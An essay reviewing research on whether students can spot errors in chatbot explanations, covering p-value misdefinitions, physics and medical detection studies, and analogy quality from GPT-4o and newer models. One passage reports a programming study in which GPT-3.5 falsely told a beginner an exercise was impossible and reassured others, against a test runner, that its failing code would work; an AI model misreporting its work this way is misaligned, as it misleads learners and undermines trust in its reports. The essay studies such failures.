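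Chatbots usually explain things in writing, which probably does little to protect learners from the illusion of having understood. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer, 2025) cites an earlier experiment that found no difference between text and video explanations in either learning or the belief of having understood. In the paper's own two studies of physics videos, learners who knew less beforehand, who are also the people most likely to need an explanation, were more prone to the illusion.

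### Good language around a wrong answer

An experiment with chatbot answers gives some idea of when readers become able to judge such answers. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023) gave 102 first- and second-year physics students three mechanics questions, each with four answers labelled as ChatGPT's. The researchers had written one of the four, a correct and complete solution. The other three came from the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, and each was wrong, imprecise, incomplete or misleading.

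The students saw little difference in the quality of the language, so they could hardly have used it to tell the answers apart. They did better at judging scientific accuracy, and on the easy and medium questions they rated the researchers' solution highest. Most of them had seen the easy question, with its solution, a few weeks earlier. The hard question, which was new to most of them, asked why scraps of paper gather in the middle of the bottom of a glass after someone stirs the water. On that question, they rated one of ChatGPT's answers as highly as the correct one.

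The better students thought they would have done on the question themselves, the wider the gap between their ratings of the correct and flawed answers. These self-estimates may partly reflect confidence, but the pattern suggests that readers get better at telling right answers from wrong ones as they learn the subject. The students also had four answers to compare, whereas someone using a chatbot normally has one. Current models would make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so students would meet wrong answers less often, but that doesn't obviously make them better at recognising one.

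### When the feeling is worth something

The feeling has some value, and even Trout says that its record is "not entirely treacherous". Darwin found natural selection a deeply satisfying explanation, and he was right. Trout's own evidence of overconfidence also gives the feeling some support, because it shows that people were right more often when they were surer. In an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, people named the more frequent of two causes of death and gave odds that they were correct. They were much too sure at both of the following levels of confidence. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, which implies being right 99% of the time, they were right 73% of the time. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time.

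A student could use this confidence to decide what to check first. It will help her most when it comes from experience with the subject. Nguyen cites an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who conclude that fluency is a good guide when a person encounters more true statements than false ones. Things often feel easy because people have dealt with them many times. A student who has worked through a hundred correct problems will find a correct step familiar, and an incorrect one may look odd to her before she can say why. The link between ease and experience is weaker when the ease comes from the writing, as it can with a chatbot. It may describe something she has never met in familiar phrases.

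A learner may not notice when her feeling of having understood is mistaken, because a good chatbot makes that feeling look reliable. If the chatbot is right nine times in ten, and its wrong explanations seem as clear as its right ones, then nine in ten of the explanations she finds clear will be right. She would do just as well by accepting every explanation, though she might conclude that she is good at judging them.

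The philosopher Henk de Regt thinks that Trout went too far in dismissing understanding as irrelevant to knowledge. His reply, *Making sense of understanding* (2004), defends a pragmatic conception of understanding that centres on scientists' skills and on whether they find a theory intelligible. This defends the ability to use an explanation better than it defends the feeling of being satisfied with it. But a student's satisfaction can match their ability more closely once they have used the explanation. In the first of Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer's studies, with 244 physics students, a task that required applying the video's content to a new situation reduced the illusion of understanding, compared with watching the video alone. The effect was moderate to large (d = 0.69, where d is the difference in standard deviations).

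A learner has more reason to trust a feeling of confusion than a feeling of clarity. Trout notes that when people misjudge their own accuracy, they systematically err towards overconfidence, so they are less likely to underrate what they know. A student who feels that she hasn't understood something is therefore probably right, and the feeling serves her well as Nguyen's signal to keep going.

She can't conclude from her confusion that the explanation is wrong, since a correct one, such as the equation for osmotic pressure, may confuse her too. Her confusion is better evidence about the explanation when she can state it as a clash with something she knows. If she is confused because she has forgotten what *hypotonic* means, the problem is her vocabulary. If the chatbot has told her that water flows until both sides are equally concentrated, she may wonder how that could happen when one side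 is pure water and the salt can't cross. That question identifies the fault in the doorway analogy. But if she asks the chatbot and gets another fluent answer, she may stop feeling confused even though the mistake hasn't been corrected.

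## Wrong explanations and whether learners notice them

A student's chance of finding a mistake in an explanation depends partly on where the mistake is, because a novice can inspect some parts of an explanation much better than others. Every explanation has premises, which are the claims it starts from, and steps, which lead from the premises to a conclusion. It also has a scope, the range of cases in which it holds, even if the writer never mentions one. Finally, it has omissions, most of them harmless.

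### Four sentences about p-values

A psychology student reading her first research paper sees that a memory course improved test scores, with "p < 0.05". She asks a chatbot what that means, and it replies: "The p-value is the probability that a result is due to chance. When p is below 0.05, that probability is below 5%. A result is false only if it is due to chance. So a result with p below 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of being false." A false result here means finding an effect where there is none, as when a useless memory course appears to work.

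The steps are the easiest part for her to check. She can see that "due to chance" keeps the same meaning throughout and that the last sentence follows from the other three. Checking the logic this way often helps. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab ran an online experiment on deceptive AI explanations and concluded that people were better at telling whether an AI system was deceiving them if they noticed logically invalid statements. But the chatbot's four sentences contain no invalid step, so they pass her check.

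The mistake is in the first premise. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) define the p-value as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if there were no effect and every other assumption behind the test were correct. They call the chatbot's version "completely backwards". The calculation assumes that chance alone is at work, so it can't show how likely that assumption is.

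A novice can test a premise if she has relevant experience. The biology student had seen salt draw water out of a cucumber, but the psychology student has no similar experience with p-values. The first sentence of the p-value explanation looks like a definition, and people normally accept definitions from whoever is teaching them.

### The sum that refutes them

A few lines of arithmetic refute the conclusion. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, imagines researchers who test 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 100 work. Their tests have 80% power, meaning they detect 80% of the effects that exist, so 80 of the working drugs give a p-value below 0.05. The other 900 drugs do nothing, but by chance 5% of them, or 45, also give a p-value below 0.05.

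| | p below 0.05 | p above 0.05 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug works | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Drug does nothing | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 results with p below 0.05, 45 (36%) are false. The familiar 5% is the share of useless drugs that pass the test (45 of 900), while the chatbot's conclusion is about the share of passing drugs that are useless (45 of 125).

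That share depends on how many of the drugs work. If half of them do, 400 working drugs and 25 useless ones pass, and only 6% of the positive results are false. *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, a reply to Colquhoun, reproduces his 36% but objects to the assumption that biomedical scientists are right about only a tenth of the ideas they test. It calculates that if they are right at least 55% of the time, no more than 5% of their positive results are false. Both sides need to know how often scientists are right to work out how many results are false, and they disagree about how often that is.

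The chatbot's explanation therefore leaves out the share of tested ideas that are true and doesn't state that its conclusion holds only where that share is high. The power of the tests also matters, and the explanation omits it.

The psychology student could do Colquhoun's sum, which needs only percentages and a division. It has the same form as the formula for what a passed check is worth, with 0.1 as the share of right answers, 0.8 as the share of right answers that pass and 0.05 as the share of wrong answers that pass. But she would have to know that the missing share matters before she thought of setting up the sum, and if she knew that, she would hardly have needed the explanation. A student checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 knows from the question what the product should be, but the psychology student can't learn what to calculate from either the question or the answer.

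She would be more likely to notice the error if she had met the same problem elsewhere. Colquhoun introduces his calculation with a screening test for mild cognitive impairment, which affects about 1% of the population. The test detects 80% of people who have the condition and gives a negative result for 95% of those who don't. If 10,000 people take it, 575 test positive, and 495 of those (86%) are healthy. Someone who has learned about screening in a medical course might recognise the same problem in the p-value.

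An extreme case could also show a student that the chatbot's rule is wrong. Colquhoun notes that homeopathic pills are identical to the placebo pills, so every "significant" result from a trial of them is false. A student who already thinks homeopathy is useless could use this to reject the rule without knowing anything about statistical power. But she would still have to look for a counterexample, and an explanation that seems complete gives her little reason to.

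If she looks up the p-value instead, she may find the same mistake. *Biostatistics*, a teaching article for clinicians, describes the p-value as the chance that a researcher is wrong to say there is a difference. Greenland and colleagues say that wrong definitions like this dominate much of the scientific literature, partly because no interpretation of these statistics is "at once simple, intuitive, correct, and foolproof". A student who picks the clearer of two explanations will tend to pick the wrong one here, because the right one needs an awkward "if" and a list of assumptions.

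### An answer that leaves out the cause

Some omissions are easier to find because the student asked for the missing part. One example is the hardest question from Dahlkemper and colleagues, why paper scraps collect in the middle of the bottom of a stirred glass of water.

The correct explanation is that friction slows the water near the bottom. This sets up a second, weaker flow, which runs inwards along the bottom, up the middle, outwards nearer the surface and down the sides. The flow along the bottom carries the scraps of paper to the middle, where they stay once the flow stops.

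ChatGPT's January 2023 version gave several other explanations, including that air bubbles lift the scraps and then escape, and that the paper becomes less dense as it soaks up water. In the answer that students rated highest of the three, the current pushes the scraps upwards, they sink because they are heavier than water, and they come to rest in the middle "due to the natural balancing of the currents". Dahlkemper and colleagues suspect that this answer did well because it contained no wrong statements and seemed to answer the question. Saying it contained no wrong statements is generous, since it begins by citing buoyancy, but they are right that its main fault is that it doesn't explain why balanced currents should leave the paper in the middle and not at the edge.

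A student who knows nothing about fluids could notice this by finding the sentence that explains "the middle" and asking whether it would work just as well for "the edge". She asked the question herself, so she can judge whether the answer addresses it. She can't do the same with the p-value explanation, because it looks like a full reply to her question about what "p < 0.05" means.

The students judged accuracy slightly better than Dahlkemper and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they describe this answer as "rated just as good as the sample solution". They found no clear difference in the ratings of language, but the students rated the correct answer slightly higher for accuracy (p = 0.01). The accuracy gap was much larger on the easy question, where the correct answer averaged 4.0 on a five-point scale and ChatGPT's three answers averaged about 2.1.

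Students who expected to do well on a question were generally better at telling its answers apart, but not on the question about paper scraps, perhaps because few of them knew enough about such flows. On all three questions, students who thought an answer was well written also tended to think it accurate (correlations of 0.45 to 0.60). This may be partly because an answer is easier to follow for someone who can see that it is right.

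Experts also have trouble with omissions. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a research review, describes a study in which expert evaluators agreed only moderately about what type of error a medical answer contained and how dangerous it was. The review concludes that an incorrect answer isn't always easy to tell from an incomplete one.

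### Errors planted in a statistics course

Dahlkemper's students only rated answers. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied people who were trying to learn. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics, put it in a Coursera-style online course, and programmed it to make specific factual errors about whatever topic the learner was studying.

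The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and used the chatbot as much or as little as they liked. They could check its replies using an online textbook and search engines. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and Li and colleagues paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. According to Stevens News, participants who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

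The 15% may understate how many people noticed the errors, because some may have had doubts without pressing the button. If everyone who noticed had then scored as well on the practice problems as the error-free group, at most about half of the participants could have noticed, even if all the others got every problem wrong. This limit is rough, because a learner who doubts a reply may still not find the right answer, but the fall in accuracy makes it unlikely that most people noticed the errors without reporting them.

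The fall is also larger than a student should expect from using an ordinary chatbot, because Li and colleagues deliberately put the errors in the topics that participants were learning. Mistakes elsewhere would have done less harm. The study was a quasi-experiment, so its two groups may have differed in ways other than the errors they saw, but a gap of about 35 percentage points is hard to explain without the errors.

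Participants often compared the chatbot's reply with what they already knew, and looked further only if the two conflicted. This saves time and works for people who know the subject, but it fails novices because they know little that a false statement could conflict with. The psychology student would have had no reason to check p-values in the textbook. Other participants assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when a topic was new to them. A follow-up by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, adds cognitive overload and a preference for short-term gains to the reasons learners miss errors.

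Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people who used a chatbot to search for information, found a similar pattern. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, each extra unit of trust was associated with about 30% lower odds of ending up with the right answer, and each extra unit of chatbot literacy with about 50% higher odds. When the chatbot was right, trust was not associated with lower odds. The study treats this as a sign of overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's wrong answers. Neither study shows that lowering people's trust would make them better at finding errors, because people who know a subject well may both trust chatbots less and catch more of their mistakes.

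### Who loses most from an error

Li and colleagues found that people who had used chatbots less, and people whose first language was not English, were less likely to report errors. When the chatbot made errors, practice scores fell further for participants with less prior knowledge and for women. The reason for the gender difference is unclear. The effect of prior knowledge is easier to explain, since someone who already knows some statistics can solve a problem her own way even if she doesn't notice the chatbot's error.

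*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review, describes similar research in computing education, in which stronger novices could ignore an AI tool's poor suggestions, while struggling students were misled further by them. If this is common, wrong explanations will widen the gap between stronger and weaker students as well as lower average performance.

The undetected errors also harmed participants' self-efficacy, their belief in their own ability to succeed. A student who trusts and follows a wrong explanation, then gets the problem wrong, will blame herself and may also blame the problem. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), researchers gave beginners a coding task designed so that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, would fail. After several failed attempts, the chatbot told one participant that the exercise was impossible,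 and the participant closed the session. With other participants, it contradicted the test runner, a program that checks whether code works, for example by reassuring them that its solution would work.

These beginners had a very good outside check, a test runner that clearly showed the code was wrong. But it didn't show whether the chatbot, the exercise or the beginners themselves were at fault. The chatbot's explanation of the failure was also wrong.

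### Students who knew they were judging

The results can be very different when researchers ask students directly whether an answer is right. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, gave 38 engineering students four multiple-choice questions, two on mechanics and two on electricity and magnetism. Each came with an answer and a brief rationale from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each pair, one answer was wrong, and the model also got that question wrong in most of 100 attempts. The students said whether each solution was correct and how confident they were.

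They rejected the wrong mechanics solution 36 times out of 38 and the wrong electricity and magnetism solution 34 times, for an overall detection rate of 92%. They also rejected right answers 21% of the time, four times in mechanics and 12 times in electricity and magnetism.

In their results, Deutsch and Oca write that students were less accurate at rejecting hallucinated solutions than at accepting correct ones, but in their discussion they state the opposite, which matches these figures. They also conclude that engineering students "do not reliably detect" wrong solutions, which is a pessimistic reading of 70 correct rejections out of 76.

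Their abstract reports that students who used AI more often were worse at detecting hallucinations. Detection was scored as the number of correct judgements out of four, and in 16 of their 22 mistakes the students rejected a right answer. The frequent users may therefore have accepted more wrong answers or rejected too many right ones. The correlation has a p-value of 0.025, which is not the probability that the correlation is false.

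A larger study, *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful for evaluating AI outputs?* (Waldock, Lam and colleagues, 2025), gave less encouraging results. Waldock and colleagues showed 148 final-year medical students in London ten exam questions with GPT-3.5's answers, five of which were wrong. The students were about eight weeks from their final exams. On the median question, 61% of them judged the answer correctly; guessing would get about 50%. Excluding students whose reasons were vague or inaccurate lowered the figure to 56%.

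Averaged over the questions, the students caught 71% of the wrong answers but also rejected 43% of the right ones. The detection rate can't be interpreted without the second figure, because a student who called every answer wrong would catch 100% of the wrong ones without being able to tell them from the right ones.

The table presents the three studies' results in comparable terms. The last column gives the chance that an answer a learner accepts is correct, assuming the chatbot is right nine times in ten.

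| Study | Learners | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | 177 people learning introductory statistics | about 15% | – | 91% at most |
| Waldock and colleagues | 148 final-year medical students | 71% | 43% | 95% |
| Deutsch and Oca | 38 engineering students | 92% | 21% | 99% |

The figure for the statistics learners assumes that they accepted every answer they didn't report and never reported a right one. Even then, their acceptance barely raises the chance that an answer is right above the chatbot's initial 90%. The engineering students' judgement was a strong check, since they accepted right answers ten times as often as wrong ones.

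### Why the rates are so far apart

Most of the engineering students were probably not novices. Deutsch and Oca admitted only students who had taken, or were taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism, and the mechanics questions came from the Force Concept Inventory, a test of the most basic ideas in Newtonian physics. Many participants could presumably work out the answer and see whether GPT-5.1 had chosen the same letter. This is a sensible check, but a learner who couldn't have answered the question herself can't use it. Li and colleagues come much closer to testing such learners, because their participants were using the chatbot to learn the material.

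The difficulty of a question, as well as a learner's training, affects whether she notices a wrong explanation. The medical students had studied for years, but they faced questions from their final exams. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite another study, in which medical trainees detected AI hallucinations with 55% accuracy overall and 44.2% in complex cases. Detection probably depends on how much a person knows about the specific question, and a final-year student can know little about a rare disease.

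The task differed too. Deutsch and Oca's students had to mark each solution "correct" or "incorrect" before they could move on. They had also rated their own ability to detect AI hallucinations at the start of the survey, so they knew to expect errors. Li and colleagues told their participants to report problems, but those participants were busy with statistics and had to decide for themselves which replies to check. A student who could find a mistake if asked to look for it may miss it while trying to solve a problem.

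Asking people to recall the errors they have met introduces another distortion. Shoufan and Esmaeil's computer-engineering students mostly described invented citations and information. The two researchers suspect that these were the errors students could see, not necessarily the most common ones. Students need to know the subject to spot flawed reasoning, so they seldom report it. Most of the hallucinations they reported were also in coding and technical topics, which they knew best. A student who remembers catching several fake references but no faulty arguments may decide that her chatbot reasons well.

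The share of wrong answers is the largest difference between these experiments and ordinary study. In Deutsch and Oca's survey and in the medical exam questions, half of the answers were wrong. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on a trial in UK classrooms where errors were much rarer. Human tutors reviewed every message that LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, drafted for pupils, and flagged factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts (0.1%). One draft read, "So you're saying the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2?", and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. Another contained the Chinese word for "triangle" in the middle of an English message.

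The true number may be higher, because tutors could flag only the errors they noticed and would have missed any that matched their own misconceptions. Both drafts also consisted mainly of questions to the pupil, which leave less room for error than a full explanation. A chatbot that explains an unfamiliar topic at length may well be wrong more often.

Errors this rare would make even the engineering students' judgement much less useful. Suppose they saw 10,000 messages, 14 of them wrong, and rejected right and wrong messages at the same rates as in the survey. They would reject 13 of the wrong messages and about 2,100 of the right ones. More than 99% of their rejections would be mistakes, compared with 19% in the survey, for the same reason that so many of Colquhoun's positive results are false. A sensible student who kept finding her objections unfounded would probably stop raising them,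 and would then be likely to accept the 14 wrong messages too.

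## Analogies and knowing only one side of the comparison

A novice can check only the half of an analogy that is about something she already knows. Suppose a chatbot tells someone new to electricity that current in a wire is like water in a pipe. The psychology student had no experience to compare with a definition of the p-value, but this learner has used taps and hoses for years, so she can tell whether the analogy describes water correctly. She can't tell whether electricity behaves the same way, because that is what she is trying to learn.

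### What an analogy carries across

Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) sets out rules for what people carry over from the base of an analogy to its target. Gentner and Gentner's *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (1983) illustrates them by comparing an atom (the target) to the solar system (the base). The rules separate attributes, which describe one thing (the sun is yellow), from relations, which connect two or more (the planets revolve around the sun). Someone who hears the comparison pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets, then infers that the electrons revolve around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

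She also leaves out some relations. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but people tend to carry over only the difference in mass, because it belongs to a connected system of relations in which the sun attracts the planets and so keeps them in orbit. The difference in temperature plays no part in that system. Gentner calls this preference for connected relations *systematicity*, and it is why one good comparison can teach a student so much at once.

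According to Gentner, the rules for interpreting an analogy depend on how a person's knowledge is organised, not on what it is about. They therefore produce false inferences as readily as true ones. A student who follows them perfectly will still conclude that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, a picture physicists gave up about a century ago. Gentner and Gentner call such inferences "attempted predications" because people still have to check them against the target, and a novice knows little about the target.

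The learner can still tell whether the base is familiar, whether the facts about it are right and whether each object keeps the same role throughout. But an analogy can pass all these checks and be wrong about the target.

### Two resistors, side by side

The choice of base matters a great deal in analogies for a simple circuit. Current, measured in amperes, is the rate at which charge flows past a point. A battery's voltage drives the current, and a resistor restricts it. By Ohm's law, current equals voltage divided by resistance, so a 12-volt battery drives 2 amperes through a 6-ohm resistor.

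Suppose a student adds a second 6-ohm resistor in series, so that the current passes through one and then the other. The total resistance rises to 12 ohms and the current falls to 1 ampere. If she instead adds the second resistor in parallel, on its own branch beside the first, each resistor has the full 12 volts across it and carries 2 amperes. The battery then supplies 4 amperes, which contradicts the beginner's rule that more resistors mean less current. The arrangement also matters when she adds a second battery, which doubles the voltage in series but leaves it unchanged in parallel.

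Gentner and Gentner compared how well two common analogies work for these circuits. In one, water flows from a raised tank (the battery) through a pipe with a narrow section (the resistor). In the other, a crowd pushes along a passage and each resistor is a gate.

| Circuit | Current | Crowd and gates | Water, with resistors as obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One battery, two resistors in series | 1 ampere | Less than with one resistor, because everyone must pass both gates | Less, because there are two obstacles |
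| One battery, two resistors in parallel | 4 amperes | More, because there are two ways through | Less, because there are two obstacles (wrong) |
| Two batteries in series, one resistor | 4 amperes | No clear answer | More, because stacked tanks double the height of the water |
| Two batteries in parallel, one resistor | 2 amperes | No clear answer | The same as with one battery, because tanks side by side are no higher than one |

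One interviewee first pictured water and decided that a pipe that splits into two narrow ones would carry less, so "you should not get as much current". The interviewer suggested thinking of a crowd. The interviewee then pictured two gates side by side, saw that twice as many people could get through, and reached the right answer.

The water analogy is right about parallel resistors. Two narrow pipes side by side, each under the full pressure, carry twice as much water as one. People go wrong because they think of a narrow pipe as an obstacle and expect two obstacles to let less water through than one. The crowd analogy can mislead in a similar way. Gentner and Gentner reason that two gates in a row let fewer people through than one, but a student who pictures turnstiles may decide that two in a row let through just as many people an hour as one.

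A student who has only one of these analogies gets no warning about the circuits it doesn't suit. If water has helped her understand batteries, she has good reason to trust it when she gets to resistors.

### How well people know the base

Gentner and Gentner ran two small experiments to test whether people reason from such analogies or only borrow their vocabulary. In the first, 36 high-school and college students who knew little physical science said how the current in each circuit would compare with that in a simple one. Afterwards they reported how they had pictured electricity. The seven who had consistently pictured a flowing fluid and understood how water behaves did better on batteries than on resistors. The eight who had consistently pictured moving objects did better on resistors.

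The analogies predict this pattern, but the evidence is weak. It comes from 15 of the 36 participants, and although Gentner and Gentner report p < 0.05, their test statistic gives about 0.053. The participants also chose their own analogies, so those who pictured crowds may have differed in other ways from those who pictured water.

In the second experiment, Gentner and Gentner assigned the analogies, teaching 18 people about electricity using a water tank, a water pump or a crowd of mice urged on by a loudspeaker. Of those who learned about the mice, 93% said that two parallel resistors would pass at least as much current as one, compared with 63% of the two water groups combined. That scoring counts "the same" as correct, although the right answer is "more". On a stricter measure, the mouse group still scored highest, with 71% against 50% for the pump and 40% for the tank, but with so few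 people the gap could be due to chance.

The prediction about batteries failed. People who learned about the tank did no better than the others on parallel batteries, and on one measure the mouse group did best. Gentner and Gentner then looked at how well the participants understood the base itself. On questions about the rate of flow in their own base, the three groups got between 32% and 42% right, about what they would get by guessing among "more", "less" and "the same". Later interviews suggested that even college-educated people often think water flows strongly near its source and weakens along the pipe. Many make the same mistake about electric current.

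A novice may therefore not fully understand even one side of the comparison. Everyone has used a tap, but few people have had to predict what two tanks side by side would do, and a learner can apply only what she already understands about the base of an analogy. She can at least check this for herself by asking what the water would do before she applies the water analogy to a circuit. If she doesn't know, she can't use the analogy to learn about the current.

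### Medical students and the plumbing of the body

An analogy that suits a beginner can cause trouble later. Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988), in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, describe misconceptions they found among medical students through open-ended discussions. Teachers often use household plumbing to explain what opposes the flow of blood. The analogy works well for resistance, which depends mainly on how wide the vessel is. But blood vessels also stretch, and the heart has to set the blood moving again at every beat. Both affect the opposition to flow in ways that have no counterpart in a rigid pipe under steady pressure.

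The students had usually received a complete explanation of all this, but some ignored the extra factors and others treated them as kinds of resistance, for example by assuming that stretchiness matters only because a stretched vessel is wider. They knew that blood vessels aren't rigid, but they hadn't revised the conclusions that depended on pipes being rigid.

Students also make up misleading analogies. As a single skeletal muscle fibre stretches, the force it can produce rises, levels off and then falls. As the heart fills with more blood, its output also rises and levels off. Many students infer that the heart's output must eventually fall too, and they attribute heart failure to overstretching. In a living heart, output doesn't fall this way, and heart failure causes the heart to enlarge. Spiro and colleagues found the same mistake among physicians and in some medical textbooks.

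This false analogy does well by the standards a novice can apply. The two graphs look alike, the quantities seem to correspond, and both tissues are muscle. Each resemblance makes the others more convincing, until the student feels that an analogy with so many resemblances must be right. Its systematicity misleads her, because a connected set of relations is more persuasive than a single one, whether or not it holds in the heart.

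Spiro and colleagues leave the detailed results of the discussions to other papers, so their report is better evidence of how such mistakes arise than of how common they are.

Spiro and colleagues propose using several analogies, each of which corrects the last. For example, a muscle fibre shortens when tiny arms on one filament pull the neighbouring filaments towards the middle. Teachers compare the arms to a rowing crew, which gives a good picture of them but suggests that they all pull at once and in the same direction. Spiro and colleagues therefore replace the crew with two crews that row towards each other. Because oars slip through water without pulling anything in, they add a turnbuckle, a threaded fitting that draws two rods together. A woven finger trap then shows that there is a limit to how far the fibre can lengthen, and a galley whose coxswain calls on individual rowers shows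 that only some of the arms pull at any moment. Students learn to picture whichever parts of the analogies suit the question.

The method is plausible, but Spiro and colleagues had not completed a formal test of the combined images when they wrote. It also depends on an expert, because Spiro and colleagues could choose the turnbuckle only by knowing where the rowing analogy was misleading. A novice can ask a chatbot for a second analogy, but she can't tell whether it corrects the first.

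Comparing the two analogies may still help her. If the water analogy seems to imply less current through parallel resistors and the crowd analogy implies more, she has misunderstood one of them or one of them is misleading, and she has a precise question to look up. Agreement is less informative, because two analogies can share a fault. If the biology student asked for another analogy for osmosis and got ink spreading through a glass of water, that analogy would also imply that the two sides end up equal.

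### What was wrong with GPT-4o's analogies

Shao and colleagues give the most detailed evidence here on analogies from a language model. They asked GPT-4o for three analogies for each of ten concepts in high-school physics and biology, and marked the errors. They then added four instructions to the prompt to prevent these errors, and asked for 30 more analogies. Finally, they had GPT-4o choose the best of the three new analogies for each concept.

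| | First 30 | 30 after the warnings | 10 that GPT-4o chose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects break physical laws or common sense | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| One object plays different roles | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| The text contradicts itself | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The analogy misrepresents the concept | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Free of error | 16 | 16 | 6 |

Some analogies had more than one fault. The warnings did not change the number of correct analogies. GPT-4o's six out of ten is barely better than the five or so it would have got by choosing at random.

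Using the text and her knowledge of the base, a reader could notice the first three faults in the table but not the fourth. At least eight of the 14 faulty analogies in the first batch had objects that behaved impossibly, so at most six were faulty only because they misrepresented the concept. Suppose a careful reader rejected every analogy with any of the first three faults and kept all the correct ones. She would keep 16 correct analogies and at most six faulty ones, so at least 73% of those she kept would be correct, compared with 53% of the whole batch. Checking the base is therefore worth the effort, even though she could still learn something false from the faulty analogies that remained.

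### What pupils learned from them

In their classroom test, Shao and colleagues used analogies for four concepts the pupils had not yet studied. In biology, the analogies for blood sugar regulation and the immune response were both correct. In physics, the analogy for wave-particle duality was correct but asked pupils to imagine something that doesn't exist, and the analogy for nuclear fission and fusion was incorrect. The pupils, aged 15 to 17, had 25 minutes to answer 20 multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence in each answer. Of the 49 who took part, five were excluded because they left too many blanks.

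Pupils who had the analogies did better on the biology questions than those who had only the textbook explanations (p = 0.042). There was no clear difference in physics. In interviews, pupils said the physics explanations were short enough to follow unaided, whereas the analogies helped them follow the long biology ones. Analogy quality could also explain the difference between the subjects, since only the physics pair included an incorrect analogy. Shao and colleagues ran dozens of comparisons on these 44 pupils, so the gain in biology is encouraging but needs repeating.

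The analogies had a clearer effect on confidence, raising it in both subjects. Of the four concepts, wave-particle duality showed the strongest link between having an analogy and being confident (p = 0.025), although the analogy had no detectable effect on pupils' scores for that concept. Within each group and concept, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.2 and 0.2 (on a scale from −1 to 1).

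The interviews also help to explain why the accurate analogy for the immune response misled some pupils about which cells recognise an invader. The analogy left this point out, but the textbook explanation on the same sheet included it. Two of the four interviewees who had analogies said that they read the analogy first and didn't return to the textbook explanation if the analogy seemed to answer the question. The sense of understanding that an analogy gives can therefore discourage a learner from checking another source, even when it is readily available.

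Some pupils recognised that the nuclear analogy was wrong. Even so, the group given the analogy scored no higher than the textbook group on any of the five nuclear questions, so there is no sign that the analogy helped.

### What teachers could see

The same model's analogies were more useful to people who knew the target. Shao and colleagues gave a physics teacher four analogies and a biology teacher nine, and let them decide what to use in a week of lessons. The teachers used six of the 13 and modified three of those. The biology teacher kept a comparison of antibodies to security guards, but had the guards capture intruders instead of eliminating them. The teacher rejected a comparison of joining amino acids to mixing building materials because it missed the point of the reaction. The replacement compared the reaction to knocking down the walls between classrooms.

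Teachers also made choices that had little to do with accuracy. The biology teacher dropped the analogy of a high-speed elevator for how proteins speed up reactions. Because elevators carry things, pupils might have confused it with the conveyor belt, the teacher's analogy for proteins that transport substances. A novice reading about the elevator on its own could hardly have foreseen that problem.

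The physics teacher reported that the class with analogies scored nearly 20% higher on a ten-question homework assignment than a similar class without them. Each teacher taught both classes and knew which one had the analogies, so this is weak evidence about how much analogies help. The teachers' revisions are better evidence of what a learner working alone lacks.

The physics teacher thought GPT-4o made mistakes because it tried to find a counterpart for every feature of a concept. Dominoes are a good analogy for a chain reaction, but the conversion of mass into energy has no everyday equivalent. A student can ask for an analogy for one feature at a time, though she may not know which features have a good one.

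### Newer models

Barakat and Kochmar (2026), in *Teaching Through Analogies*, tested 12 models newer than GPT-4o, including DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-4-Fast. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not among the 12, scored their analogies from 1 to 3. The analogies averaged 2.46 for coherence (whether the comparison made intuitive sense) but only 1.84 for whether the correspondences between base and target were sound.

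If those scores are right, the models did best on the quality that a novice can judge most easily. The averages don't show whether the most coherent analogies also had the soundest correspondences, so coherence may still be of some use as a check. The soundness scores are also the least certain. Seven graduate students rated a sample of the analogies, and they agreed least about soundness, both with one another and with Claude. Barakat and Kochmar chose the 12 models partly for their low cost, so stronger models may do better.

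Noviello, Birillo and Migut (2026), in *ANVIL*, report better results from GPT-4o itself. Eleven computing educators rated its analogies for nine topics, such as recursion and merge sort, on two four-point scales, one for how much of the concept the analogy covered and one for how consistent its correspondences were. The median ratings were 3 or 4 for most topics. The prompt may have helped, because it gave the model a definition of the concept and required a counterpart for every property in it. The educators were also judging whether the analogies were good enough for teaching, which is a more lenient standard than being free of errors.

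Neither study tested learners, so neither can say whether students have become any better at telling a good analogy from a bad one.

### Asking where the analogy fails

A student who knows that every analogy has limits can ask the chatbot what they are. Gray and Holyoak (2021) argue that comparing a cell to a restaurant kitchen can be valuable if the instructor recognises the analogy's shortcomings, such as the fact that kitchens don't reproduce by splitting in two. A student working alone has no instructor, so she has to rely on the chatbot to recognise them.

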